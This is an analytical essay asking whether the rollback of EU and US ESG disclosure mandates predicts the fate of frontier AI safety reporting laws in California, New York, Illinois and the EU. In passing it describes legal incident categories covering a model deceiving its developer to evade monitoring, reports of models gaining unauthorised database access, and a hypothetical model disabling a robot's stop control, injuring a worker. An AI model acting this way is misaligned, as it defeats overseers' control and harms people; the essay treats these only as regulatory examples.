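# What the rollback of ESG disclosure mandates predicts for mandatory AI safety reporting

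## What ESG and AI safety reporting laws ask for, and how such laws are undone

An ESG disclosure mandate is a law or rule that makes companies report on environmental, social or governance matters, such as their greenhouse gas emissions, the treatment of workers at their suppliers, or their controls against bribery. Governments wrote many such mandates in the early 2020s. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union cut back its sustainability reporting and due diligence laws, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) abandoned its climate disclosure rule, and a US appeals court blocked parts of California's climate disclosure laws.

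Over the same period, California, New York, Illinois and the EU began to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a computing threshold set in law. These laws rely heavily on documents. A developer may have to publish a safety framework, its account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. For a new model, it may have to issue model documentation, a report on the model's uses, limits, tests and risks that developers often call a model card, system card or transparency report. If a model causes serious harm, or nearly does, the developer may have to send an incident report to a public authority. Few authors have published work on whether the fate of the ESG mandates helps predict what will happen to these newer duties.

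### A truck maker's sustainability report

Volvo Group, a Swedish maker of trucks, buses and construction machines, employs about 99,000 people and had sales of SEK 479 billion (€43 billion) in 2025. Its annual report for that year includes 46 pages of sustainability statements, which the company wrote to follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, the EU's list of what to report.

A company using that catalogue must first decide which topics are material, meaning important enough to include. Under financial materiality, it reports only what affects its own value. Under double materiality, it also reports its effects on people and the environment. US securities law uses financial materiality, and EU law uses double materiality (Fisch and Miazad, *Sustainable Finance and Corporate Law*, 2026).

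Volvo Group repeats its double materiality assessment every year, rating each topic for impact and for financial risk or opportunity. Emissions from the goods and services it buys score high for impact and low on the financial scale, while corruption scores low for impact and high on the financial scale. A purely financial test could therefore exclude supplier emissions and keep corruption. Forced and child labour count as material even if the company finds few cases or none, because any case would be severe.

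Companies report emissions in three scopes. Scope 1 covers greenhouse gases from a company's own operations, which for Volvo Group were 203,000 tonnes in 2025. Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, which were 54,000 tonnes based on its own supply contracts, or 157,000 based on the average mix of each local grid. Scope 3 covers the rest of the supply chain and the use of the products. The company reports 9.2 million tonnes for purchased goods and services, and 228.4 million for the use of the trucks and machines it sold that year, over their whole working lives. Its own operations account for about a thousandth of the total, and a law that excluded Scope 3 would leave out almost all of a truck maker's emissions. The largest figure is also the least certain, because the company calculates it from assumptions about distance driven, fuel consumption and years in service. The assumed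 years in service currently affect the result most.

An outside check of such a report is called assurance. Limited assurance means the checker noticed nothing wrong, while reasonable assurance is closer to a financial audit. The accounting firm Deloitte gave Volvo Group's sustainability statements limited assurance and warned that this level is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. Its staff mainly asked questions, ran analytical checks and tested samples. Deloitte also cautioned that actual outcomes will probably differ from the company's forecasts.

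A due diligence duty goes further than any of this, because it obliges a company to look for harm in its own operations and supply chain and address what it finds, as well as report on it. This is a much larger task than counting tonnes of emissions. Volvo Group, for example, has more than 50,000 supplier locations in the first tier of its supply network alone, and says it usually has less visibility into the deeper tiers.

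### An AI developer's safety framework

OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. In its announcement of 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) presented the document as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements.

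The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI sorts these risks into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For most categories it sets three tiers of capability. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, with tools attached, it can make a biological threat without human help. Manipulation has no tiers yet, and OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

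Tests before release help determine whether a model has crossed into a new tier, but no score decides this alone. OpenAI describes the decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the remaining risk is too high, the company commits not to release the model without further safeguards. Because this commitment governs conduct, the framework is closer to due diligence than to emissions reporting, although OpenAI itself judges what level of risk is acceptable. OpenAI also commits to documenting its assessments in a model report, sending reportable incidents to the authorities by the legal deadlines, and reviewing the framework at least once a year.

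The framework contains less that an outsider could check than the truck maker's report does. Anyone can compare the truck maker's 228 million tonnes with the previous year's 249 million. The framework describes the procedure OpenAI intends to follow, but readers have to wait for the model reports to see how it went. Outside auditors examine the company's information security, but for the risk assessments, the framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from independent experts.

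This lightness is partly deliberate. California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, kept the transparency requirements, and a committee analysis for the California Assembly called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

### How disclosure could reduce harm

*Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, a review by Christensen, Hail and Leuz of the economics of corporate social responsibility (CSR) reporting, covers effects on capital markets, on stakeholders other than investors, and on the reporting firm's own behaviour. Regulators should be considered separately from the other stakeholders, which gives three ways a published report can reduce harm: investors and customers react to it, regulators learn from it, or the company changes because of what it has to measure.

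The market route has the clearest theory. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, apply it to AI with a standard formula for the risk-adjusted value of an investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (how widely the outcomes could vary), and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. In an invented case with an expected return of 10, a standard deviation of 4 and a λ of 0.5, the investment is worth 8. If a safety report persuades investors that the standard deviation is 10, the value drops to 5, and the developer has a financial reason to make its models safer. Insurers can react similarly by raising premiums, and large customers by asking for evidence before they buy.

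The market route is weakest in the term E(X), which, as Tomei and colleagues note, stands for private returns and leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it. If a model's advice started an epidemic, outsiders' losses would far exceed what shareholders had to lose. The market route therefore works best for harms that also hurt the company financially, which are the harms that financial materiality covers. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

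Companies publish a lot without a law, which raises the question of why one is needed. Fisch and Miazad report that 99% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest US firms, issued a sustainability report in 2024, and that about 79% disclosed Scope 3 emissions. Critics said the reports were hard to compare, favoured good news and often came from marketing staff, with little legal oversight. AI reporting also began voluntarily. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had a public policy on extreme risks since 2023, and other developers adopted similar policies before any law required them.

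The regulatory route does not depend on investors caring about the reports. An authority that receives incident reports from every developer could spot a pattern that no single developer can see, and a legislature could learn from model documentation whether its light rules are enough. Tomei and colleagues cite a similar argument that published audit findings can show regulators and scientists how AI systems behave and where they fail. But someone in government has to read the reports, understand them and have the power to act.

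A reporting requirement can also change what a company does before outsiders read the report. Volvo Group collects carbon footprints for individual products from its suppliers, partly replacing estimates from industry averages, and a purchasing department can use such figures to choose between suppliers. Similarly, an AI developer that must describe its safety tests has to run some. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, says the law keeps existing commitments from being "abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition grows. I expect the law to hold developers to only part of what they have promised, since Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy separate from the document they wrote for the law.

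It is hard to tell from a company's own figures whether this internal route works. Volvo Group's emissions from the use of its products fell by 31% between 2019 and 2025. The company attributes the drop to energy efficiency, sales volumes, distance driven and product mix. In construction equipment, the main cause was lower sales.

### The forms of rollback

Rollback here means any weakening of a mandate. It takes several forms, which differ in who can carry them out and how easily they can be reversed.

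| Form | What happens | What would restore the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The legislature or agency removes the law or rule | A new majority has to adopt it again |
| Delay | The text stands, but the deadline moves | Time, unless lawmakers step in again |
| Narrower scope | Fewer companies have to report | An amendment that brings them back |
| Softer duties | Companies report less, or face weaker checks | An amendment that restores the duties |
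| Refusal to defend | The government stops arguing for its own rule in court | New leadership, if the rule survives that long |
| Injunction | A court bars enforcement, often while a case continues | A ruling in the government's favour |
| Non-enforcement | Officials leave breaches unpunished | New officials or new priorities |

A delayed law can take effect unchanged without another vote, while reviving a repealed law takes a new majority, possibly in a worse political climate. Delay is therefore milder in principle, though it also gives opponents time to prepare a deeper cut. A law can also be weakened in more than one way in succession. Fisch and Miazad describe how the SEC first suspended its climate rule and then, in March 2025, voted to stop defending it, which left the rule formally in place but without effect.

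An injunction against one reporting law can make others easier to challenge. Opponents of California's climate laws argued, among other things, that the laws compel speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to do that. If a court accepts this argument, lawyers can use it against other reporting laws, including those on AI.

State laws also face the danger of pre-emption, in which federal law displaces them. Whether this amounts to rollback depends on what Congress puts in their place. A broad pre-emption clause with weak federal duties would work much like a repeal, and the states could not reverse it by themselves. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that a federal AI law displace state law only in the specific functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting.

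### Why mandates fall, and what follows for AI

The number of firms that bear the cost may explain why ESG mandates are rolled back. Fisch and Miazad report that expense and Scope 3 were among the most frequent objections in the record number of comments on the SEC's proposal. ESG mandates reach companies in every industry, and those companies pass the questions on to their suppliers. Frontier AI laws bind only a few developers, so they should be more likely to survive if mandates are undone because many firms bear the cost.

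The effect of partisan identity is less certain. Fisch and Miazad argue that climate disclosure became part of a wider backlash against ESG, and they count 21 US states with some form of anti-ESG legislation. On this account, the outlook for AI reporting depends on whether it also becomes identified with one party. They also stress that the SEC's legal basis was weak, because Congress gave it a mandate to protect investors and markets but not the climate. State legislatures have wider powers than the SEC, but the First Amendment binds them too.

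The ESG mandates may have been hard to defend against complaints about cost because there was little evidence of their benefits. AI safety laws could be even harder to defend, because nobody can count the rare catastrophes a law prevents. Timing may also have hurt the ESG mandates. Many of the cuts came before the affected companies had filed their first report, when they could already see the expense but nobody yet relied on the information. California's AI law has passed that stage, since it took effect on 1 January 2026 and developers have published frameworks under it.

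Foreign trade pressure may also help undo such laws. State attorneys general in the US have warned Microsoft, Google and Meta against complying with EU sustainability laws, according to Fisch and Miazad, and a bill in Congress would bar American companies from following foreign due diligence rules of this kind. All three companies also develop AI models, so the EU's AI rules could face the same opposition.

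Depending on which of these causes mattered most, AI reporting could go the same way as ESG reporting, it could fare differently, or the outcome could depend on how lawmakers design the duties. One argument that AI is different is that a regulated company has asked for more regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53. I don't think this settles much. Fisch and Miazad note that Apple, Salesforce and Ikea supported California's climate legislation, and an appeals court still blocked part of it. A law's design might matter more than corporate support, if a narrow statute that covers few companies and has a secure legal basis can survive where a broad agency rule could not.

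A handful of cases cannot cleanly separate six causes. The SEC's rule had a partisan label, a contested legal basis and no first reports, so we cannot tell from its failure which of them was decisive. Comparing it with the EU's laws helps a little. Fisch and Miazad consider the EU's climate disclosure regime to be on much stronger legal footing than the American one, and the EU cut its laws anyway, so a weak legal basis is not necessary for a rollback, though it could still be enough to cause one. The cases are also not independent. American state officials fought the SEC's rule in court and threatened companies that complied with the EU's laws, so the rollbacks are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be.

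## What frontier AI reporting laws require today

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share most of their wording. The EU regulates the same developers through its AI Act, which has a lower computing threshold and much larger fines. Under the Act, developers send more of the paperwork to the regulator and publish less of it. As of early December 2026, only the Californian and European rules apply. New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

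### The company writes its own rules

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the governor after the veto of SB 1047. The group summed up its principles as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning. Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Because developers hold much of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own risk management, but it makes them disclose it and gives public bodies some means of checking. The disclosures then become evidence for later laws.

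SB 53 turns this into a duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets the capability thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer describes its own approach to each topic, and the law sets no threshold, test or acceptable level of risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

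Once a large developer has published its framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for departing from it. It faces the same penalty for a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The text doesn't limit this ban to official filings, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. The developer may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

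Under the EU's sustainability standards, a company that decides climate change is material must report its Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions in tonnes. It must calculate Scope 2 in two ways, which is why Volvo Group gave two Scope 2 figures. Readers can therefore compare two truck makers' emissions, but they cannot compare two AI frameworks in this way if one developer has three tiers of biological risk, another has two, and each defines its tiers differently.

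Letting developers write their own rules also gives them a reason to be vague. Suppose one developer promises six weeks of testing before each release and another promises "appropriate" testing. If both test for four weeks, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. A lawyer would advise the first developer to promise less next time. The ten compulsory topics and developers' wish to look responsible to customers limit this vagueness, but neither forces a developer to commit to anything measurable.

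John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends this kind of law as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep particular tests or danger levels out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave the contents of the reports so open. A law could require every developer to state how long it tested a model and what access outside evaluators had, and those questions would still make sense after the tests changed.

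### What the public sees and what only the state sees

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, and it excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form.

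The developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of release. A large developer's report must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can instead publish the same information in a model card or system card.

Developers don't need such a report for models they keep in-house, because the duty begins when they make a model available to others. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. These summaries are confidential, so if a developer keeps a powerful model in-house for months, the public may learn how the company handles such models in general but not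 learn anything about that specific model.

Incident reports are confidential too. Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

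Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report with anonymised totals.

The list is narrow. Before passing the bill, legislators limited some categories to events that cause actual harm, according to the committee's analysis. The theft of a model's weights is not reportable if nobody gets hurt. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A developer would usually not have to report such a break-in unless it injured someone or involved the kind of deception on the list. That is a serious limitation for a law meant to produce evidence, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues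 say California will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government.

Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

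SB 53 provides few ways to verify what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, the Attorney General can sue, and employees who work on these risks have legal protection if they report a danger or a breach. But the act gives no one the power to inspect a model and doesn't require developers to commission audits. California has since added a scheme for independent verification organisations under SB 813. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the California State Senate describes it as voluntary.

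### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act replaces the original text and follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, with the same thresholds, ten topics and definition of an incident.

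The New York State Legislature made several of the duties stricter. A developer must describe its practices "in detail" and report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that names their main owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and share the cost of administering the law. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law.

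Unlike any Californian agency under SB 53, that office can write rules to implement the act, and it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. In California, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the definitions, and the legislature has to adopt them. New York can therefore change the duties it imposes faster. But opponents can challenge an agency's rule for exceeding the agency's mandate, as they did with the SEC's climate rule, and a new administration can withdraw the rule without a vote in the legislature.

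Illinois's governor signed the third law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going significantly further than the other two because it requires an independent audit every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor has access to the unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and transparency duties. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The developer still writes its own framework, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak one.

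The Illinois duties take effect in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for disclosure statements and whistleblower protection, and 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits. The act sets no later date for incident reports, so these also appear to start in 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to send them to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

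Lawyers disagree on whether the three laws form a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto standard, since the laws are largely harmonised and developers operate their models nationwide. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The framework requirements are closer to a national standard, because a document that covers the ten topics in enough detail for New York should satisfy all three states. The deadlines, filings and audits vary more by state, which adds work for developers, but these requirements hardly conflict.

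### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models. Every provider must keep technical documentation for the regulator, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, using 10²³ computing operations in training is a sign that a model is general-purpose, so these duties also apply to models well below the frontier. A separate California law, AB 2013, has a similar requirement to publish a summary of training data.

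The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure the model against attack, and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of the provider's revenue.

The act states these duties in a few lines, and the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the act. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which is also its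 public summary under the code, uses the same four. The state laws do not mention manipulation.

A signatory writes its own safety framework, as in California, and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also sends a model report for each model it puts on the market. It publishes summaries of both only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The EU prescribed sustainability reporting item by item, but it has let AI developers write many of their own rules. The main difference from California is that the AI Office receives a fuller account than any American state does, while the public has a weaker claim to see it.

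The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Fines under the act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

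| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | More than 10²⁵ for systemic risk; about 10²³ for basic duties |
| Revenue threshold for full duties | More than $500 million a year, with affiliates | Same | Same | None |
| Public | Framework; transparency report | Same, plus a list of developers that file | Same as New York, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training data; summaries of framework and model report where necessary |
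| Government only | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Same | Same | Full framework and model reports; technical documentation on request; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |
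| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Attorney General; emergency management agency for disclosure statements | European Commission, through the AI Office |
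| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from August 2026; older models by August 2027 |

California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just reaches the revenue threshold and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum for the larger developer would be $600 million. The American figures are per violation, however, and none of the three acts explains how to count violations. If a court counted each missing document or each day of delay separately, the total could grow quickly.

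### How many companies the laws cover

New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that file disclosure statements, but filing doesn't start until January, and California has no register. Any current count of large developers is therefore an estimate.

The thresholds exclude almost everyone. A modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips. A bank or hospital that adapts someone else's model is not covered, because the thresholds apply to the computing power that the developer itself used.

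The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the firms that the Illinois law covers. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, are almost certainly covered too. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia may be, depending on how much computing power they have put into their own models, and so may the largest Chinese technology groups, if the states apply the laws to them. The revenue test would not exempt any of these companies, because it counts the revenue of the whole corporate group. Each state law probably covers five to twelve large developers.

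Developers above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue form a second tier, which probably has only a handful of members. They must report incidents and provide a basic transparency report on matters such as a model's intended uses and supported languages. But in all three states the civil penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under these laws for failing to report.

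The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth as high. A developer could reach it by training a model on about 2,900 of the same chips for 100 days. Providers with little revenue are covered too. Perhaps 15 to 25 providers, including Europe's Mistral, fall under the heavier duties, and several dozen more fall under the basic ones.

These numbers support the idea that AI reporting directly burdens few firms, which was one reason to expect it to outlast the ESG mandates. But the numbers are likely to rise, because the thresholds are fixed and more companies will cross them as chips improve and training budgets grow. SB 53 accounts for this by directing the Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list the choice of which companies to cover among California's open design questions. Lawmakers could also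 extend coverage to smaller developers, since the legislature wrote into SB 53 that these developers may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

### One developer's year

All the duties in current law will apply in 2028 unless they are changed. Consider a hypothetical San Francisco company that year. It earned $2 billion in 2027, has customers in all three states and in Europe, and has signed the EU code.

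The developer starts the year with its framework on its website and its disclosure statements up to date in New York and Illinois. Every three months it sends all three states a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. In January it is also training a new model, about which it notified the European Commission the previous autumn, when it learned that the training run would pass 10²⁵ operations.

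On the day the model comes out in March, the company publishes a system card that describes its tests for catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. One card can serve all three states, though Illinois requires the summaries in machine-readable form. The AI Office receives a longer model report with details that the public card leaves out. None of the four jurisdictions requires approval before release, so the company can go ahead if it decides under its own framework that the remaining risk is acceptable.

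On the morning of Monday 5 June, the company learns that the model, while running warehouse robots for a customer in Illinois, disabled the control that staff use to stop them, and that a robot then broke a worker's arm. Because this loss of control caused bodily injury, it counts as a critical safety incident. The company must report it to Illinois and New York by Thursday morning and to California by 20 June. If the company believes that the same fault could seriously injure someone at another warehouse, it must warn a suitable authority by Tuesday morning. If the accident had happened in Rotterdam, the EU code would have allowed 15 days to report a serious injury, or ten days to report a death.

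The reports to the states need only include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and, on the forms the states must provide, whether the event involved internal use. The reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders might see the accident only as an anonymous entry in an annual report months later, unless the worker, the customer or a journalist tells them.

In September the company reviews its framework, as it must at least once a year. It decides that one of its biological tests is too cautious and raises the score at which extra safeguards apply. Within 30 days it publishes the new version with a justification. The states cannot reject the change. The AI Office also receives the update and has more grounds to object, because the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of what their frameworks contain.

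In the autumn, the Illinois auditor finds that the company skipped a test in March that it had promised in its framework. The company can redact the report before publishing it, but only for reasons the law allows, which do not include avoiding embarrassment. All three Attorneys General could now sue over the same missed test. If each won the maximum for a single first violation, the company would owe $3 million, or 0.15% of its revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be $60 million.

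## How the European Union cut its sustainability reporting and due diligence laws

The EU's rollback covered two laws. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of December 2022 requires the companies it covers to include a sustainability statement in their annual reports. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) of June 2024 requires very large companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and the environment. In February 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed to cut back both. A year later the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, enacted deeper cuts than the Commission had proposed. The cuts removed about nine in ten companies from the scope of the reporting directive and about seven in ten from the scope of the due diligence directive.

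### The two directives as adopted

The CSRD was due to apply in stages, starting with listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, which published their reports for 2024 in 2025. Other large companies were to follow in 2026, and listed small and medium-sized companies a year later. Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* explains that a company counted as large if it met two of three criteria: 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and a balance sheet of €25 million. The Commission also had a mandate to write extra standards for individual sectors and, if it found this feasible, standards for reasonable assurance by October 2028.

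The CSDDD covered fewer companies but required more of them. It applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in worldwide turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €450 million in turnover inside the EU. The law required them to deal with harm in their supply chains and to adopt a climate transition plan to bring their business into line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. A common EU rule entitled people to compensation if they suffered damage because a company neglected its duties. The largest companies were to start complying in 2027, so no company had yet had to comply when the Commission proposed cutting back the law.

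### From burden reduction to Omnibus I

Efforts to lighten these rules began before the European elections of June 2024. In late 2023 the European Commission asked for evidence on reporting requirements in general, and 193 organisations and individuals replied, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Business associations sent 84 of the replies, companies 35 and non-governmental organisations 18. The replies mainly called for simpler rules on sustainability.

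After the elections this became part of a wider programme. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He described the sustainability reporting and due diligence frameworks as "a major source of regulatory burden". He also considered the move to a low-carbon economy essential to Europe's long-term prosperity, so both sides in the later dispute could quote the report. In January 2025 the Commission set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and 35% for small and medium-sized ones.

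The Commission published its proposal, known as Omnibus I because it amended several laws together, on 26 February 2025, when the CSDDD was eight months old. One draft directive postponed deadlines. The other changed the substance and would have kept the CSRD only for companies with more than 1,000 employees and either €50 million in turnover or a €25 million balance sheet. Albuquerque (2025) told the Parliament in *Answer given by Ms Albuquerque on behalf of the European Commission* that this would remove about 80% of companies from its scope. The Commission also proposed to soften the duties in the CSDDD but left its thresholds alone.

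### How the Commission prepared the proposal

Under its own rules, the Commission should carry out an impact assessment and a public consultation before it proposes a law of this importance. It skipped both, citing urgency. Civil society groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) found that the Commission interpreted urgency so broadly that its leadership could have declared anything urgent. The rules allow exceptions in urgent cases but do not define urgency. The decision also found that the request to skip the usual steps came from the top of the Commission and was poorly documented. The Commission did not seek a broad and balanced range of views, and it kept no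 clear record of having checked the proposal against the EU's climate goals, a check that the European Climate Law requires.

Other Commission departments had less than 24 hours to comment on the draft, from Friday night to Saturday night, instead of the normal ten days, according to ESG News' *EU Watchdog Criticizes Commission for Fast Tracking Cuts to Sustainability Rules*. The Ombudsman concluded that these failings, together with others in how the Commission prepared proposals on migrant smuggling and farm policy, amounted to maladministration.

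The Commission defended its haste. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman asks European Commission for clarification* quotes the Commission's deputy chief spokesperson, Arianna Podestà, as saying that it had acted "quickly to avoid unnecessary delays and additional costs", because some duties were about to take effect. That was a good reason for postponing the reporting deadline, since companies in the second wave were due to report in 2026 on a year that had already begun, and they needed to know whether to keep collecting data. But it was a poor reason for the permanent cuts, because the Commission had time for an impact assessment once the EU had moved the deadline, and the CSDDD was not due to apply until 2027 anyway.

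The Ombudsman issued her recommendations in November 2025, while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the cuts, which went ahead. The Commission has since promised to record and explain such exceptions. But its list of grounds for urgency includes the "political context", which the Ombudsman called too vague. The same rules apply when the Commission prepares changes to the AI Act, so they would do little to protect that law if the Commission's leadership wanted to cut it quickly.

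### The delay came first

The Parliament and the Council adopted the postponement in April 2025, less than two months after the proposal. The "stop-the-clock" directive, formally Directive (EU) 2025/794, gave companies in the second and third waves of the CSRD two more years to start reporting and moved the start of the CSDDD from 2027 to 2028. Companies in the first wave had to keep reporting, but the Commission issued a separate "quick fix" for them in November. It postponed some requirements and extended the phase-in periods for others, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC publishes “Quick Fix” Delegated Regulation in Official Journal* (2025).

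A delay was easy to agree on because those who wanted to abolish the duties and those who only wanted to adjust them both preferred it to letting them take effect on schedule. It also postponed most of the start-up costs of reporting, so lawmakers could still promise to spare companies from them. If the second wave had reported in 2026, thousands of companies would already have paid for new data systems and advice, and an exemption would have saved them less.

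### The Parliament's votes and the final thresholds

The Council agreed its position on the substance in June 2025. In October the Parliament narrowly rejected a negotiating position that its centrist groups had agreed in committee. On 13 November the centre-right European People's Party relied on votes from groups further to the right to pass one with deeper cuts. Negotiations between the institutions opened five days later and took three weeks, and the Parliament approved the result on 16 December, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Omnibus I*. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), is dated 24 February 2026 and has been in force since 18 March.

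| | As adopted | Commission proposal, February 2025 | Directive 2026/470 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRD: EU companies covered | Two of three: 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million balance sheet; also listed smaller companies | More than 1,000 employees, and either €50 million turnover or €25 million balance sheet | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover |
| CSRD: companies dropping out | – | About 80% | About 90% |
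| CSDDD: EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover | Unchanged | More than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion turnover |
| CSDDD: foreign companies covered | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | Unchanged | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
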